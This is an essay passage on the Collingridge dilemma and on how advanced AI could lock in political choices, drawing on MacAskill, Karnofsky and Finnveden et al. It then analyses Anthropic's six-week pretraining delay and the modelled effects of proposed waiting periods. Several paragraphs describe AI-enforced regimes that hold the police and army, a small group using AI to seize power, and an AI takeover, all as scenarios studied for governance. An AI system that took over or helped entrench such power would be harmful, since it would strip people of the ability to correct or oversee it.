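The dilemma has exceptions. Refrigerators had contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for more than forty years when chemists worked out in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut them and later ended nearly all production. This was easier because a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes. Leaded petrol is another exception. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, when it was new and easy to stop, yet some drivers could still buy it until 2021, because of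 commercial power more than ignorance.

Collingridge advised people to prefer choices they can easily correct, because they will often choose wrongly. This advice helps with choices about a chemical or a keyboard, but not after a choice that nobody can correct.

### How a decision about AI could last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could let people keep a political choice in force for as long as civilisation survives. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can. In the paper, a feature of society is locked in once the range of its possible long-run outcomes has shrunk greatly. This definition is broader than the usual one, because the feature may keep changing.

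*Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how choices made in a short period could last. A government that no outsider can challenge trains an AI to enforce a constitution. It gives the AI authority over the police and army, which by then consist largely of machines, and stores copies of it in many places. The working AI changes as it learns, so officials regularly reload an original copy to check that the current one still follows the same rules. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever somebody disputes the American constitution.

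Keeping several copies of a constitution makes it conceivable to preserve it for very long periods. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of damage in any year, a single copy lasts about a century on average. If there are three copies, and once a year a machine restores any copy that differs from the majority, most of them will be damaged in the same year only about once in 3,400 years. With eleven copies, that happens about once in two billion years. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, and a war or a computer virus could destroy them all at once. Even a perfectly preserved constitution is also useless if nobody can enforce it.

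Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, lists reasons past rulers couldn't keep their societies from changing. Rulers die and can't watch everybody, and younger people with other values replace the old. Droughts and shortages upset rulers' plans, and many governments want to improve things anyway. Karnofsky thinks technology could weaken all of these obstacles, especially in a society of digital people, minds that run on computers and need not age. MacAskill adds that rulers could choose the next generation's values when they design it, or that believers could alter their own minds so that no evidence would change their beliefs.

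A regime would not need all this on its first day. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. The table shows how much a regime's survival depends on how its risk of losing power changes over time.

| Risk of losing power | Chance of still holding it after about 10,000 years |
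|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | Practically zero |
| 10% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 35% |
| The same periods, but the risk halves each time | 81% |

In the last case the chance stays at about 81 percent for good. In the middle one it keeps falling, though very slowly.

### Objections to lasting lock-in

Past attempts most resemble the first row. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that a national constitution typically lasts about 19 years. If half of the remaining constitutions failed every 19 years, fewer than one in 5,000 would survive from 1789 to 2026. The American one has survived, so the risk of failure clearly differs between constitutions. MacAskill suggests that its drafters may even have shaped the very long run, if the United States leads in AI and builds liberal ideas into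 the institutions that follow. However, this example is the most successful case, and later Americans had to amend the constitution to abolish slavery.

MacAskill answers that past turmoil doesn't prove there will be future turmoil, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The analogy is weak because we don't know whether societies have stable states to settle into, as the ball does. The list of causes is a better reply. If most regimes fell because rulers died, made mistakes or lost control of their soldiers, and technology removes those causes, the old failure rate no longer applies.

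Competition between societies is the hardest cause of change to remove, because a government with complete control at home can still lose a war. The blog Overcoming Bias raised this objection, and Karnofsky concedes that technology seems less likely to help with competition than with the other causes. Still, the first country with advanced AI might gain a technological lead of centuries within months, or the great powers might divide up space by treaty. Settlements around other stars might also be easy to defend. These are only possibilities, and Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his case.

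He also argues that a society that stays open to change keeps running the risk of lock-in, because it could lock itself in later and then be unable to reverse it. If the risk were 1 percent per century, an open society would have a 63 percent chance of locking itself in within 10,000 years. This makes eventual lock-in more likely, but it weakens the case that the present is pivotal, because people in later centuries would face the same choice. Karnofsky answers that this century might determine whether the future holds lock-in, relentless competition or open-ended change, and that settling this would itself be the lasting choice. Even without lock-in, he thinks people would have only one chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one that isn't.

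People who want to improve the distant future need to have lasting effects and to predict whether those effects will be good. *Persistent Path-Dependence* makes the second condition explicit. Sceptics reply that nobody can say whether American or Chinese dominance would be better a million years from now. MacAskill points out that anyone who fears an AI takeover already makes a judgment of this kind, since a civilisation of machines would probably continue after the takeover.

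He applies the same reasoning to extinction, which many people regard as the one event whose effects surely last. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. On these guesses, it would stay empty only about a quarter of the time. The guesses are far too uncertain to guide policy, but he is right that how long an effect lasts depends on what would have replaced it.

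### Which decisions can wait

If AI will soon give much better advice, people might do best to postpone their hardest decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept this argument for many problems, because AI that speeds up technology can also speed up work on the harm that technology causes. They make an exception for dangers that arrive before the helpful AI does, and for opportunities that close early. Their clearest example is a small group that uses AI to seize power, since that group would then control every later decision. They also see a reason to agree soon on how to govern space and share the gains from AI. Nobody yet knows who will benefit most, so all sides have some interest in fair terms.

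Collingridge's trade-off gives a rough rule for such cases. If waiting a year would raise 2q − 1 from 0.2 to 0.6, waiting is worthwhile as long as more than a third of the options stay open. By this test, detailed rules about star systems can probably wait, but safeguards against a coup probably can't. The rule assumes that the advice will be honest and that the people in charge will want to hear it, neither of which is certain.

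### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that pretraining would not begin before January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

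In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Both numbers can be right. Six weeks is the delay to one training run, while two to three days is the delay to a level of ability that a company reaches through many runs and a great deal of other research. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. They can test ideas on smaller models, improve existing ones and begin the January run with better methods than they had in November. What they mainly lose is six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would make their research 6 percent faster than the one they use now, the loss is

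42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

of work. The 6 percent is an assumption chosen to match the group's result, and the full model has many more parts, but it shows how a long pause in one activity can become a short delay overall.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated how a waiting period would affect when superintelligence arrives, using the same AI Futures model that Lifland used for two earlier milestones.

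| Waiting period for every new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The 14-day wait has a far larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model, and each late model delays the next one further. All the estimates depend on one forecasting model, and an earlier version of it badly underestimated the recent speed-up at Anthropic. The exact numbers are therefore not very reliable, but the gap between the two kinds of measure is so large that it would remain even if the estimates had sizeable errors.

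Rivals limit what a single company can achieve. If Anthropic is three months ahead and loses three days, the world gets dangerous AI three days later, but if another company is level with Anthropic, the world may get it no later. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining one year would take almost 150 delays of two and a half days each, assuming rivals made no progress. A mandatory 60-day wait for every company would gain about a third of a year. Lifland thinks the world needs many years and that America's lead over China is far shorter, so he favours an international agreement, while Amodei still opposes a halt.

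Anthropic's decision could have effects beyond days of delay. Six weeks of security work might prevent a theft, and a better-aligned model might pass its good behaviour on to the successors it helps to build. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". Amodei also expects competitors to copy responsible practices once these help Anthropic to recruit. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, which encourages competitors to race.

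Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and needed its computers for the next stage of training anyway.

The 14-day wait is more likely to have lasting effects than the six-week delay, because others can adopt it. Lifland values it partly as practice for longer waits. If Congress required it of every company, Anthropic's experiment would resemble the customs official's clause in the Treaty of Rome, a small provision that other people built on. If no other company or government adopts it, the modelled effect is a change of a few weeks in Anthropic's own schedule.
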